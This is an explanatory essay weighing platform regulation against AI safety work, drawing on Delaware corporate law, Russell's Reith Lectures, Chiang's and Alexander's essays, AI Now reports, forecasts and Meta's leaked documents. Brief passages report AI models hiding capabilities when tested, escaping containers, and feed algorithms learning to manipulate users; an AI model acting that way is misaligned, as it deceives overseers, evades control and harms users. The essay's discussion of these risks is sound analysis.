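# Regulating Large Technology Firms as an Alternative to AI Safety Work

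## The proposal and the background it needs

Some writers on technology policy argue that effort now going into artificial intelligence (AI) safety work should go into regulating existing technology companies instead. AI safety work is the research and policy that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The companies these writers want to regulate are platform firms, large companies such as Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple that run a digital service on which other people publish, trade, advertise or search.

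The computer scientists Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin made the argument in an article, and it came up again in November 2023, when the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech*, Riekeles and von Thun (2023) criticised the summit for "fixating on far-flung existential risks over tangible everyday harms". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. They thought the summit's biggest failure was that it offered nothing meaningful on reining in dominant corporations.

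In its strict form, the proposal would move researchers, money and legislative time from AI safety to platform regulation. A milder form would only deal with platforms first. Riekeles and von Thun fit neither exactly, because they would still regulate AI but focus on the large companies behind it. They want competition authorities to break up anti-competitive deals between large technology firms and AI start-ups, and lawmakers to place heavy legal duties on the companies that supply the largest AI models.

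### Four claims

The proposal rests on four claims, and evidence can bear on each of them:

1. Platform firms do serious harm and do not correct it themselves.
2. Law can correct it.
3. Extreme risk from advanced AI is too uncertain or too distant to come first.
4. Attention to one problem takes from the other.

If platforms do harm and law can reduce it, that is a reason to regulate them, but not in itself a reason to do less about AI. The case for doing less also depends on the claims about extreme risk and scarce attention. The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) reject the idea of a trade-off in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that many rules against today's AI harms are also first steps towards controlling more dangerous systems, and that fear of catastrophe can win votes for regulation from people who are not moved by concerns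 about privacy or discrimination. Their subject is AI's own harms, present and future, so their argument applies only partly to regulating platforms. For example, a law on app-store fees does much less for AI safety than a law on testing AI models.

Competition for limited resources is easier to see inside a single agency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office must divide their resources among several kinds of risk. If they overestimate the danger of losing control of AI systems, they may give less attention to more immediate and measurable harms. The paper still supports further research on loss of control. The tradeoff also applies in the other direction, since time a regulator spends on platforms is time it can't spend on AI catastrophe. Economists call this effect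 crowding out, but showing that it exists does not settle which problem should get priority.

### Who decides in a company

The claim that firms do not correct their own harms is partly about corporate governance, the rules and bodies that decide what a company does and who can stop it. Shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors. The board guides strategy, oversees risk management, and appoints and can replace the chief executive. Executives run the business day to day, and auditors check the accounts. Shareholders' votes constrain the board, but dual-class shares can weaken that constraint by giving founders more votes per share than other investors.

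Delaware's law on directors' duties matters most here because it governed Meta when a shareholder sued the company's directors in 2022. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, describes two duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and courts step in only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves. If directors meet both duties, then under the "business judgment rule" a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly.

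Scholars disagree about whether directors may also favour outsiders. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a non-binding international standard that governments revised in 2023, says boards should deal fairly with workers, customers and affected communities, partly on the ground that doing so creates value for shareholders. Delaware's courts are stricter. In the takeover case *Revlon* (1986), the state's Supreme Court allowed a board to look after other groups only if stockholders get some related benefit. Law professors have argued for decades that directors have more freedom, or that the law is unclear. Miller (2023) replies that the court settled the point long ago and that directors must always manage for the stockholders.

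The dispute matters less in practice, because a board that pays for child protection can say it is guarding the company's reputation, and under the business judgment rule courts will rarely question that explanation. The law therefore lets directors spend on outsiders' safety but doesn't require them to when the spending doesn't benefit stockholders.

### Externalities

An externality is a cost that a company's activity imposes on people who have no part in its decisions. Pollution is the standard example. A factory that chooses a cheaper, dirtier process keeps all the savings while its neighbours breathe most of the smoke, so its owners pollute more than they would if they had to pay for all the harm.

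The same arithmetic can apply to a social network. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a change to the feed would bring in $100 million a year in advertising but cost other people $300 million in fraud, lost sleep and medical bills. Shareholders would gain $100 million, while society as a whole would lose $200 million. The board has to count the $300 million only to the extent that the company bears it, for example through lawsuits or departing users. If the company bears little of it, directors who approve the change have done their duty to shareholders even though the harm continues.

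James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to close this gap in court. Most of Meta's public shares belong to large institutions that also own parts of many other companies. A fund that holds 1 percent of every company would gain $1 million from the change above through its stake in the social network, but it would lose $3 million if the costs fell on other companies in its portfolio. McRitchie argued that directors loyal to such diversified shareholders would reject such a change. Meta's directors answered that they manage the company for its own value, as the law requires.

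The judge agreed with them and dismissed the case. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, and remarked that the plaintiff "has rediscovered the concept of externalities". At this stage a court assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that Meta harmed anyone. But under the ruling, even if Meta had put engagement and profit ahead of users' safety and the wider economy, as McRitchie alleged, its directors had broken no duty by running the company for its own stockholders.

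The remedy for an externality therefore has to come mostly from outside the company. Laster lists the usual ones: prohibiting the activity, taxing it to account for its cost, or subsidizing competing activities that do no such harm. In the example, a tax of $300 million would turn the shareholders' gain into a loss of $200 million, and a board acting purely for them would drop the change. A prohibition binds the board even where the likely fine is smaller than the gain because, according to *The Delaware Way*, a director may not cause a corporation to break the law to make a profit. Companies may not always follow this rule in practice.

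A company can also voluntarily write different duties into its charter or become a public benefit corporation, as some frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models) have done. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board of such a corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. A platform firm has little incentive to make either change if its profits depend on an externality.

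### When the board does not know, or cannot act

"Governance failure" also has a narrower meaning, a failure of the company's internal oversight in which the board does not know of misconduct, or knows and cannot stop it. Delaware's test for the first situation is named after the *Caremark* case. According to *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting the company's key compliance risks, or if they had such a system and consciously failed to monitor it. This standard is hard to meet, so a board that tried in good faith but did poorly will usually not be liable.

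The standard example is an ice-cream maker whose products carried listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and whose customers died. BCLP's *Recent Delaware cases clarify Caremark oversight duties for directors and executive officers*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim against the directors proceed in 2019 because the complaint supported the inference that the board had no specific system for hearing about food safety. Contaminated ice cream harms both customers and shareholders, so a board that had known about it would have had every reason to act.

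Governance failures and externalities call for different repairs, because a board that profits from an externality may already be fully informed. Better reporting lines, independent directors and stronger shareholder votes help where information or authority is missing, but they do little where a well-informed board continues because the harmful activity is profitable. The distinction also affects how to interpret a leaked document that warns of harm. If the warning reached the directors and they kept the product as it was because it made money, the reporting system worked and the problem is an externality. If the warning stopped two levels below them, the problem may be governance in the narrow sense. If it reached directors who wanted to act and a controlling founder overruled them, the problem is that they lacked authority.

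Once a legislature forbids a harm, directors must make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for complying and that senior managers follow them. Ignoring the harm, which used to be a permissible business decision, can then become a breach of their duty of loyalty.

### AI safety work and the trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its lead writers include Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. It gives a fair picture of technical AI safety work, which it divides into four parts. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by studying how much a model helps a would-be attacker. In development, researchers try to build safer systems, for example by filtering weapons-related material out of training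 data. Control means monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where needed. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that the other work doesn't prevent, for example by patching software flaws faster.

Part of this work concerns losing control of AI altogether. Researchers want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do. The agenda also covers sexual abuse images of children, software that digitally undresses people in photographs, and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users in harmful beliefs. These harms are already happening, and platform regulators worry about some of them too. Strictly swapping AI safety work for regulation of large technology firms would take effort away from addressing these harms as well as from preventing catastrophe.

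The overlap has limits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. It narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the previous edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The report presents this narrower scope as complementing other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel, but critics could still cite it as a small example of attention moving away from those issues.

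Writers often sort all these worries into "near-term" and "long-term" ones. The labels are poor because they combine things that can vary independently: when a problem arises, how capable the AI behind it must be, how severe the harm is and how long its consequences last. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) made this criticism before the current generation of AI systems existed, and it has become more pressing since. Discrimination by automated systems counts as "near-term", yet Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, expect it to last for the foreseeable future, while problems of controlling AI, supposedly "long-term", may do significant harm within a decade. A catastrophe could also be near-term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a major biological attack with AI's help may be possible within months or years.

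Some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, within a few years. Bengio and colleagues say progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. "Too distant" is therefore a weak reason for putting extreme risk second, so the case for doing so depends on "too uncertain". Bristow and colleagues also attribute much of the disagreement between the two camps to how likely each thinks uncontrollable AI is. But uncertainty alone doesn't settle which risks should come first. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to severe harm.

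Several companies are both large technology platforms and AI developers. At the end of 2025 the European Commission supervised seven gatekeepers, firms that the EU's Digital Markets Act designates as controlling access between businesses and users: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Google also owns the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Riekeles and von Thun cite Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI as an example of the same concentration of power. Casper and Mindermann's list of participants includes staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, who contributed as individuals. A rule that changes how these firms make decisions could affect both their platforms and their AI models. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, were not among the seven, so a law that applies only to gatekeepers would not cover them.

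## The argument for putting platform regulation first

Dubhashi and Lappin published their article in the *Guardian* in December 2021, in reply to that year's Reith Lectures, an annual series of talks on BBC radio. The lecturer, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who warns that machines more capable than people could escape human control. Dubhashi and Lappin thought this was the wrong danger to put first.

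Proponents of putting platform regulation first assume that an existential threat from AI is unlikely and far off. They argue that the most immediate danger is the disinformation and extremism that social media spreads, and that a few firms with near-monopolies profit from it. They believe only law restrains such firms, so governments should regulate them now.

The near-monopolies matter because they weaken the usual check on a bad product, which is that customers leave. People who dislike their feed are unlikely to move to a rival when most of their friends aren't there. The argument would still apply in a competitive market. Ten small networks funded by advertising could all find that outrage keeps people scrolling, and a government would then need rules on how feeds work as well as on market power.

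The most immediate problem isn't always the one to address first. A homeowner with a dripping tap and a small chance of a house fire has good reason to buy a smoke alarm before calling the plumber. To justify putting platform regulation first, Dubhashi and Lappin need to show that the remote danger is so unlikely, so distant or so hard to reduce that its greater size doesn't make up for it. Their argument therefore depends largely on their premise about AI, which they wrote almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

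Supporters of putting platform regulation first also dismiss three objections: that it would curb free speech, that it would slow innovation, and that the firms can regulate themselves. The self-regulation objection is the weakest wherever the harm is an externality. The free speech objection is more serious, but it applies much more to a law that tells a platform which opinions to remove than to one that gives researchers access to its data. The effect on innovation also depends on a rule's details, since Meta could easily afford a testing requirement that would ruin a small rival.

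### What Russell said about social media

Russell agreed with much of this. In his first Reith Lecture, quoted by Leszkiewicz (2021) in *This year’s Reith Lectures ask*, he said that the algorithms behind social media feeds aren't "particularly intelligent" but have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". Their designers expected them to win clicks by showing people more of what they already liked. According to Russell, the algorithms learned to change people instead. Predictable users are easier to serve, and users with more extreme preferences seemed more predictable.

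A hypothetical example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a reader clicks on 30 percent of mild political posts and 20 percent of angry ones, but after a week of seeing only angry posts, comes to share the anger and clicks on 50 percent of them. An algorithm built to get the next click will show the mild post, but one built to get the most clicks over 30 days, at one post a day, will show the angry ones, because they get about 13 clicks while mild posts get 9. The algorithm can learn to do this from a record of which sequences of posts got the most clicks, without any concept of anger.

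Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model of users on records of past behaviour and used it to predict how people's preferences would shift under a new recommendation system. They then penalised systems that pushed people outside a range of "safe" shifts, such as those that would occur without the system's interference. The study was done entirely in simulation. It supports the claim that such systems have an incentive to manipulate people, but it doesn't measure how much any real platform has done so.

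Russell acknowledged this limit in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), where he said that nobody outside the companies knows what their algorithms do to society, because the companies keep the data to themselves. He said his claim that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people held "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". The lectures are therefore good evidence that a leading AI researcher shared Dubhashi and Lappin's concern, but weaker evidence of the harm itself.

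He also wanted the law to change. In the same interview he said that society had given algorithms "a free pass for far too long" and compared them to medicines, which killed and injured hundreds of thousands of people before governments developed a system to regulate them. He said that this system is expensive but most people think it is worth having. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary of all four talks, reports that he thought it silly to blame corporations for behaving like profit-maximising algorithms, since "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and that he said people should change those rules.

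The two sides differ mainly over what problem social media exemplify. Russell sees them as an early case of a general fault in AI design, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective at the expense of everything they left out. Social media algorithms pursue clicks at the expense of, among other things, the user's sanity. Computing's *Social media* quotes his warning that these algorithms "don't even know that humans exist" and that cleverer ones could manipulate people far more effectively. His long-term remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want, so that they ask before acting and let people switch them off.

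If Russell is right, the harm that worries Dubhashi and Lappin is also evidence for the danger they play down. On his account, a crude algorithm with a badly chosen goal did large-scale damage, and its owners had a commercial reason to leave it running. Anyone who blames social media algorithms for extremism has already accepted that a machine can do serious harm without malice or much intelligence, though it doesn't follow that a much more capable system would cause a catastrophe.

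### Corporations as the machines people fear

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had reached a similar conclusion to Dubhashi and Lappin by a different argument. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed News published in December 2017, starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation in order to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, and he asks why so many technologists take it seriously. His answer is that they run companies that already behave this way.

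Chiang compares the strawberry machine to a start-up trying to crush every rival, since both pursue one goal and ignore the consequences. The machine also lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. The people who run a corporation have that ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Nobody can switch the machine off, and in Chiang's view nobody was controlling the technology companies either, since the internet was almost entirely unregulated. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings.

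Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is sincere but misdirected. He writes that Silicon Valley has created "a devil in their own image". He is much more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. He finds it ironic that people are proposing to align AI's goals with humanity's after doing nothing to align Facebook's with the public good.

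The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied a few weeks later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that corporations resemble hypothetical superintelligent machines and says this is because both are optimisers, systems that push hard towards a goal without regard for everything else that people value. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, he writes, because it consists of people who know it, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

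Alexander objects to the conclusion Chiang draws from the likeness. Stars resemble fusion power plants because both run on nuclear fusion, but nobody would conclude from this that engineers can never build a fusion plant. A real similarity in how two things work is, if anything, a reason to think the second is possible. Alexander also distrusts the claim that technologists are projecting their own faults onto machines, since anyone who looks for such parallels will find them. Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment, but that record has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. He adds that the worry about AI did not begin in Silicon Valley, and traces it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

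A commenter on the post, komponisto, defended Chiang by arguing that his essay is about capitalism, which Chiang considers dangerous in the way billionaires think AI is. On that reading, Alexander refuted something Chiang never argued. The defence is partly right, but Chiang also writes that the doomsayers' fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. This explains the fears without allowing that evidence about AI might have caused them.

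The economist Joshua Gans found a different flaw in the logic. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (Gans, 2017) points out that if technologists fear AI only because they have seen what corporations can do, the way to calm them is to show that corporations aren't so powerful. Chiang spends most of his essay arguing that they are, and Gans could not tell whether Chiang thought AI was a problem.

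Gans also thought Chiang overstated the firms' power. Chiang had written that they escaped antitrust scrutiny because they didn't raise prices for consumers. Gans replied that Google and Facebook surely met the traditional criteria for monopoly in their main markets, and that the resulting scrutiny kept them in check. The US government has since proved in court that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising. This supports Gans's view that Google met the criteria, but not his claim that scrutiny kept it in check.

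Chiang did give direct reasons for doubting superintelligence. In the 2017 essay he noted that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used techniques that were no use for physical tasks, and that no robot could yet walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs. He later made a fuller case in the *New Yorker*. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes his target as the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI programs could design ever better versions of themselves without end. He found this idea less plausible the more closely he examined its assumptions. These arguments, unlike the comparison with corporations, can lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

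The likeness is still useful because it suggests that controlling a powerful optimiser is partly a problem of law and institutions, and that societies have had centuries of practice with one kind, the corporation. After Russell's lectures, John Naughton argued in a newspaper column, *Worried about super-intelligent machines?*, that such machines are already here in the form of corporations, which have more collective intelligence than any individual, outlive people and exist to maximise shareholder value. A reader can accept all of that and conclude that both corporations and AI need restraining.

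### Concentrated power as the common root

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on AI being weak or far off. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and says the industry's course is harmful "whether or not the technology even works well".

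The report backs this up with history. Around 2012, researchers found that they could make AI much better by feeding existing algorithms more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft and the other platform firms already had the most of both, and they quickly hired the people who could use them. A newcomer now has to rent its computers from one of these firms and often reaches its customers through another's browser or app store. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now thinks it did so because even a leading AI start-up struggles to reach users without a large platform's infrastructure.

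The same few firms then decide how AI affects everyone else. When an employer or a welfare office buys a system to screen applicants, rejected applicants may never learn that the system exists, let alone be able to challenge it. AI Now finds this pattern in banking, hiring and criminal justice. It wants clear legal limits on the most harmful uses, independent checks on AI systems at every stage, and the break-up of large companies.

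AI Now's staff applied the argument to new events in 2026. When Meta agreed in August to pay at least $12 billion to settle claims that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children, co-executive director Amba Kak called this the least the company could do. Kak told Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that fines come after the damage, and asked for "rules that go to the root cause of the business model". The AI Now Institute's *Press* page describes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, in November as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Khlaaf pointed to the established methods of risk assessment as the way to tell them apart. That is a call for a different kind of safety work, and hardly a call for none. (Kak has also said that talk of existential risk distracts from regulation,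 but that is a claim about attention and needs evidence of its own.)

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They borrow the idea of "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make each later change to a program harder. They say the United States has built up a regulatory debt by applying old laws written for other industries to new technologies. AI models are trained on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run on cloud computers, and reach people through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets, so in their view any AI law would build on inadequate rules. They want a new expert agency.

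The common root explains some harms, such as a company using its control of search to favour its own AI products, better than others. A criminal who downloads a freely available model to write fraudulent emails benefits from AI being widely spread, and breaking up Google would not stop him. Competition could also make some dangers worse, if rival laboratories skip tests that a secure monopolist would have had time to run. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's other co-executive director, complained in September 2026 of an unregulated "race to the bottom", according to the institute's list of media appearances. Antitrust law alone cannot solve that problem, because such a race requires several competitors.

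One of the report's supporting claims has also become harder to defend. In 2025 AI Now wrote that no profit-making uses of AI existed "or are even on the horizon". *Fortune* reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in three months. It made an operating loss that quarter but had made an operating profit in the previous one. The argument about power doesn't need AI Now's claim and may even be stronger without it, since firms that sell a useful and profitable technology have more power than firms whose technology is neither.

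### Three grounds for putting one problem first

These writers give different reasons for ranking platforms above extreme AI risk, and often mix them together. It helps to separate three.

**Likelihood and timing.** Dubhashi and Lappin argue mainly that platform harm is happening now, while an AI catastrophe is unlikely, or at least far off. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks risks on this basis. Its first level holds risks that people can already observe, including job losses and the concentration of power. It puts superintelligent AI with the wrong goals on the second level, as speculation. The paper objects that the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, has gone sixty years without empirical support. This is a fair but weak reason for doubt, because an intelligence explosion could not happen until someone had built very capable machines.

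**Tractability.** A problem is tractable if effort spent on it makes a difference. A regulator can order a platform to change a setting for children and then check that it has done so. A law against a machine having the wrong goals is much harder to write, because researchers lack a reliable test for them. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing AI companies over copyright, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios are mainly an outlet for fear and don't point to realistic policy. But even a rule that is easy to write may be very hard to pass. AI Now admits that the technology industry has never been better resourced and that the political environment has never been bleaker.

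If the same firms, with the same incentives, produce both today's harms and future dangers, then restraining those firms reduces both. AI Now, Ramzanali and Lenhart argue along these lines. People can accept this argument without believing that advanced AI is distant or harmless, but it holds only if the rules affect the decisions that make AI dangerous.

### How the ranking turns on three numbers

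A made-up example shows how these grounds interact. A government has an extra $100 million to spend and wants to prevent as much harm as it can over the next ten years. For each problem it multiplies the chance of the harm by its size, then by the share of it that the money would remove:

expected benefit = chance × size × share removed

Suppose platforms are certain to cause $500 billion of harm over the decade, and spending a given sum on regulation would prevent a thousandth of it, a benefit of $500 million. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost $100 trillion, an expected harm of $1 trillion. If the same sum spent on AI safety would prevent only one ten-thousandth of that harm, because nobody is sure what works, the benefit is $100 million. Platform regulation would then bring five times the benefit, even though the expected harm from AI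 is twice as large.

Changing any one of the three numbers for AI by a factor of ten reverses the order:

| Use of the extra $100 million | Chance | Size of harm | Share removed | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform regulation | 100% | $500 billion | 0.1% | $500 million |
| AI safety, starting figures | 1% | $100 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million |
| AI safety, catastrophe likelier | 10% | $100 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion |
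| AI safety, harm larger | 1% | $1,000 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion |
| AI safety, money more effective | 1% | $100 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion |

With the starting figures for size and effectiveness, the two uses tie when the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. If the money is ten times as effective, they tie at 0.5 percent. Two people could therefore agree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and still rank the problems differently, because only one thinks the research works. They could also disagree about size. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will use a far larger figure than someone who counts only people alive today.

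The comparison changes again if one measure addresses both problems. Suppose a law makes companies pay for independent checks on any widely used algorithm, whether it ranks posts or answers questions. It removes 0.09 percent of the harm from platforms, slightly less than a law written just for them, and 0.008 percent of the harm from AI, slightly less than dedicated safety work. These benefits are worth $450 million and $80 million, for a total of $530 million, which is more than either separate option achieves under the starting figures. If the catastrophe is ten times likelier or ten times larger, the AI benefit rises to $800 million and the total to $1.25 billion, so the law still comes first. Dedicated safety work comes out ahead only in the case in the last row of the table, where it becomes ten times as effective and the law does not.

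The argument for putting platform regulation first depends partly on whether safety research can wait. If a catastrophe could not happen before 2060 and safety research would be just as useful in 2040, a government could deal with platforms now and lose nothing. If the research takes twenty years, or if the important design decisions come early, delaying it is harmful even when the danger is distant.

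This calculation treats a certain loss and a small chance of a huge one as interchangeable, which many people reject, and it doesn't account for who suffers. People argue mostly about the probability, but the least certain figure is usually the share of the problem that extra money would remove.

### Is advanced AI still far off?

When Dubhashi and Lappin wrote, "far off" was a reasonable summary of expert opinion. Russell told the World Economic Forum in 2022 that the median expert expected general-purpose AI, able to do any intellectual task as well as a person, in about 2045. He leaned towards a later date himself. AI Now cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). But a researcher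 could doubt that scaling would work and still expect AGI soon by another method.

AI has improved very quickly since then. AI Now mentions Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, found that the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2 percent for a model that could use tools. Before that result, AI Now had objected that exams like this measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. The objection has merit, since real work rarely consists of questions with known answers.

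Evidence about AI's part in AI research is harder to set aside because it bears directly on the intelligence explosion. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is not an intelligence explosion, but it is the kind of feedback that Good described and that *Humanity in the Age of AI* had said nobody had observed.

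Forecasts have changed too. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195*, a widely read newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AI would match people at any task in five to ten years. By October 2026, he expected AGI within two or three years, according to the *Free Press Journal* article *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis sells AI, and AI Now argues that constantly promising imminent AGI keeps investors paying, so his forecast deserves somewhat less weight. Other experts remain more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full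 automation was 2040.

Even Erdil's figures are hard to reconcile with "far off". A one-in-five chance within a little over two years is too high for a government to leave to its successors, and 2040 is only 14 years away.

Faster progress doesn't refute the separate claim that such a catastrophe is unlikely. A very capable machine might turn out to be easy to control, or companies might keep it away from anything dangerous. In November 2026, Khlaaf objected that extinction claims lack substantiation, an objection that would hold whether AGI came in 2028 or 2058. However, some of the intermediate steps have become less speculative. Butterick, who is skeptical of science-fiction scenarios, accepts that AI systems could hack their way out of the containers meant to hold them, and says this is already happening. He also thinks a catastrophe from badly aligned AI is much more likely than one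 from AI with malignant intentions of its own.

The argument from likelihood and timing therefore holds only in part. Someone can still put platforms first by arguing that a catastrophe is improbable, but they have to base this on evidence about AI systems, not on the assumption that advanced AI is far off. In the invented example, shorter timelines would raise the chance of a catastrophe within the decade. Platforms would stay first until that chance passed 5 percent, or a much lower figure if safety work is effective.

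Shorter AI timelines weaken the tractability argument less, because the methods for regulating a company don't become less useful when AI improves. But the advantage in tractability depends on how well the laws work in practice, and a platform law that takes ten years to pass and enforce may come too late to have its intended effect. Safety research has the same problem, since it also takes years.

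The overlap between the two concerns has grown since 2017, when Chiang wrote that Mark Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI" and that Google's DeepMind laboratory was nothing to worry about compared with Google's hold on online business. Meta's chief warned that "superintelligence is arriving", according to a November 2026 headline in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). If that warning is even roughly right, the company that runs Facebook and Instagram is also a source of the danger that Dubhashi and Lappin set aside, and a law that changed how Meta tests and approves its products could reduce both risks. But forcing Meta to sell Instagram would leave its AI laboratory as it was, with somewhat less advertising money to spend.

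## What court records and internal documents show about platform firms

Meta is the best-documented platform firm, because former employees have leaked thousands of its internal documents and American states have obtained more through lawsuits. The first claim behind the proposal is that platform firms do serious harm and do not correct it themselves. The documents are better evidence that firms leave harm uncorrected than that the harm is serious. A memo can prove that an executive received a warning and turned down a remedy, but surveys and experiments are needed to find out how many people the product injured.

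### Who can overrule Mark Zuckerberg

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds nearly all the Class B shares.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which 13 carry ten votes each and 87 carry one. The 13 shares have 130 votes and the other 87 have 87 votes, so 13 percent of the shares have 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60 percent. More generally, if a fraction x of the shares carries ten votes each, its part of the vote is

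10x / (1 + 9x)

A founder with this kind of share can hold more than half the votes, and so control the company, while owning just over one eleventh of it (about 9 percent).

In early 2025, Meta had about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 340 million Class B shares. Class B made up about 13 percent of the stock but had about 61 percent of the votes. If Mark Zuckerberg opposed a resolution on child safety and every other shareholder backed it, the resolution would get about 39 percent of the vote and fail. He can also replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists Delaware as its state of incorporation, so the directors still owe the duties of care and loyalty that Delaware law imposes.

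Founders argue that dual-class shares let a company accept short-term losses without fear of a takeover, which can also help users. In early 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook was showing people fewer viral videos, and that this had cut the time they spent on it by roughly 50 million hours a day. A chief executive who feared for his job might not have made that change. But Zuckerberg's voting control also protects him if he puts time spent on Facebook ahead of users' interests.

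### What executives knew and what they decided

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on them that September, and she testified to the US Senate in October. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' later lawsuit against Meta to those articles.

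The most quoted document is a 2019 slide in which Instagram's researchers wrote that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. On that reading, if 60 percent of girls had felt bad about their bodies, the slide's figure would amount to 20 percent of all girls. Meta added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

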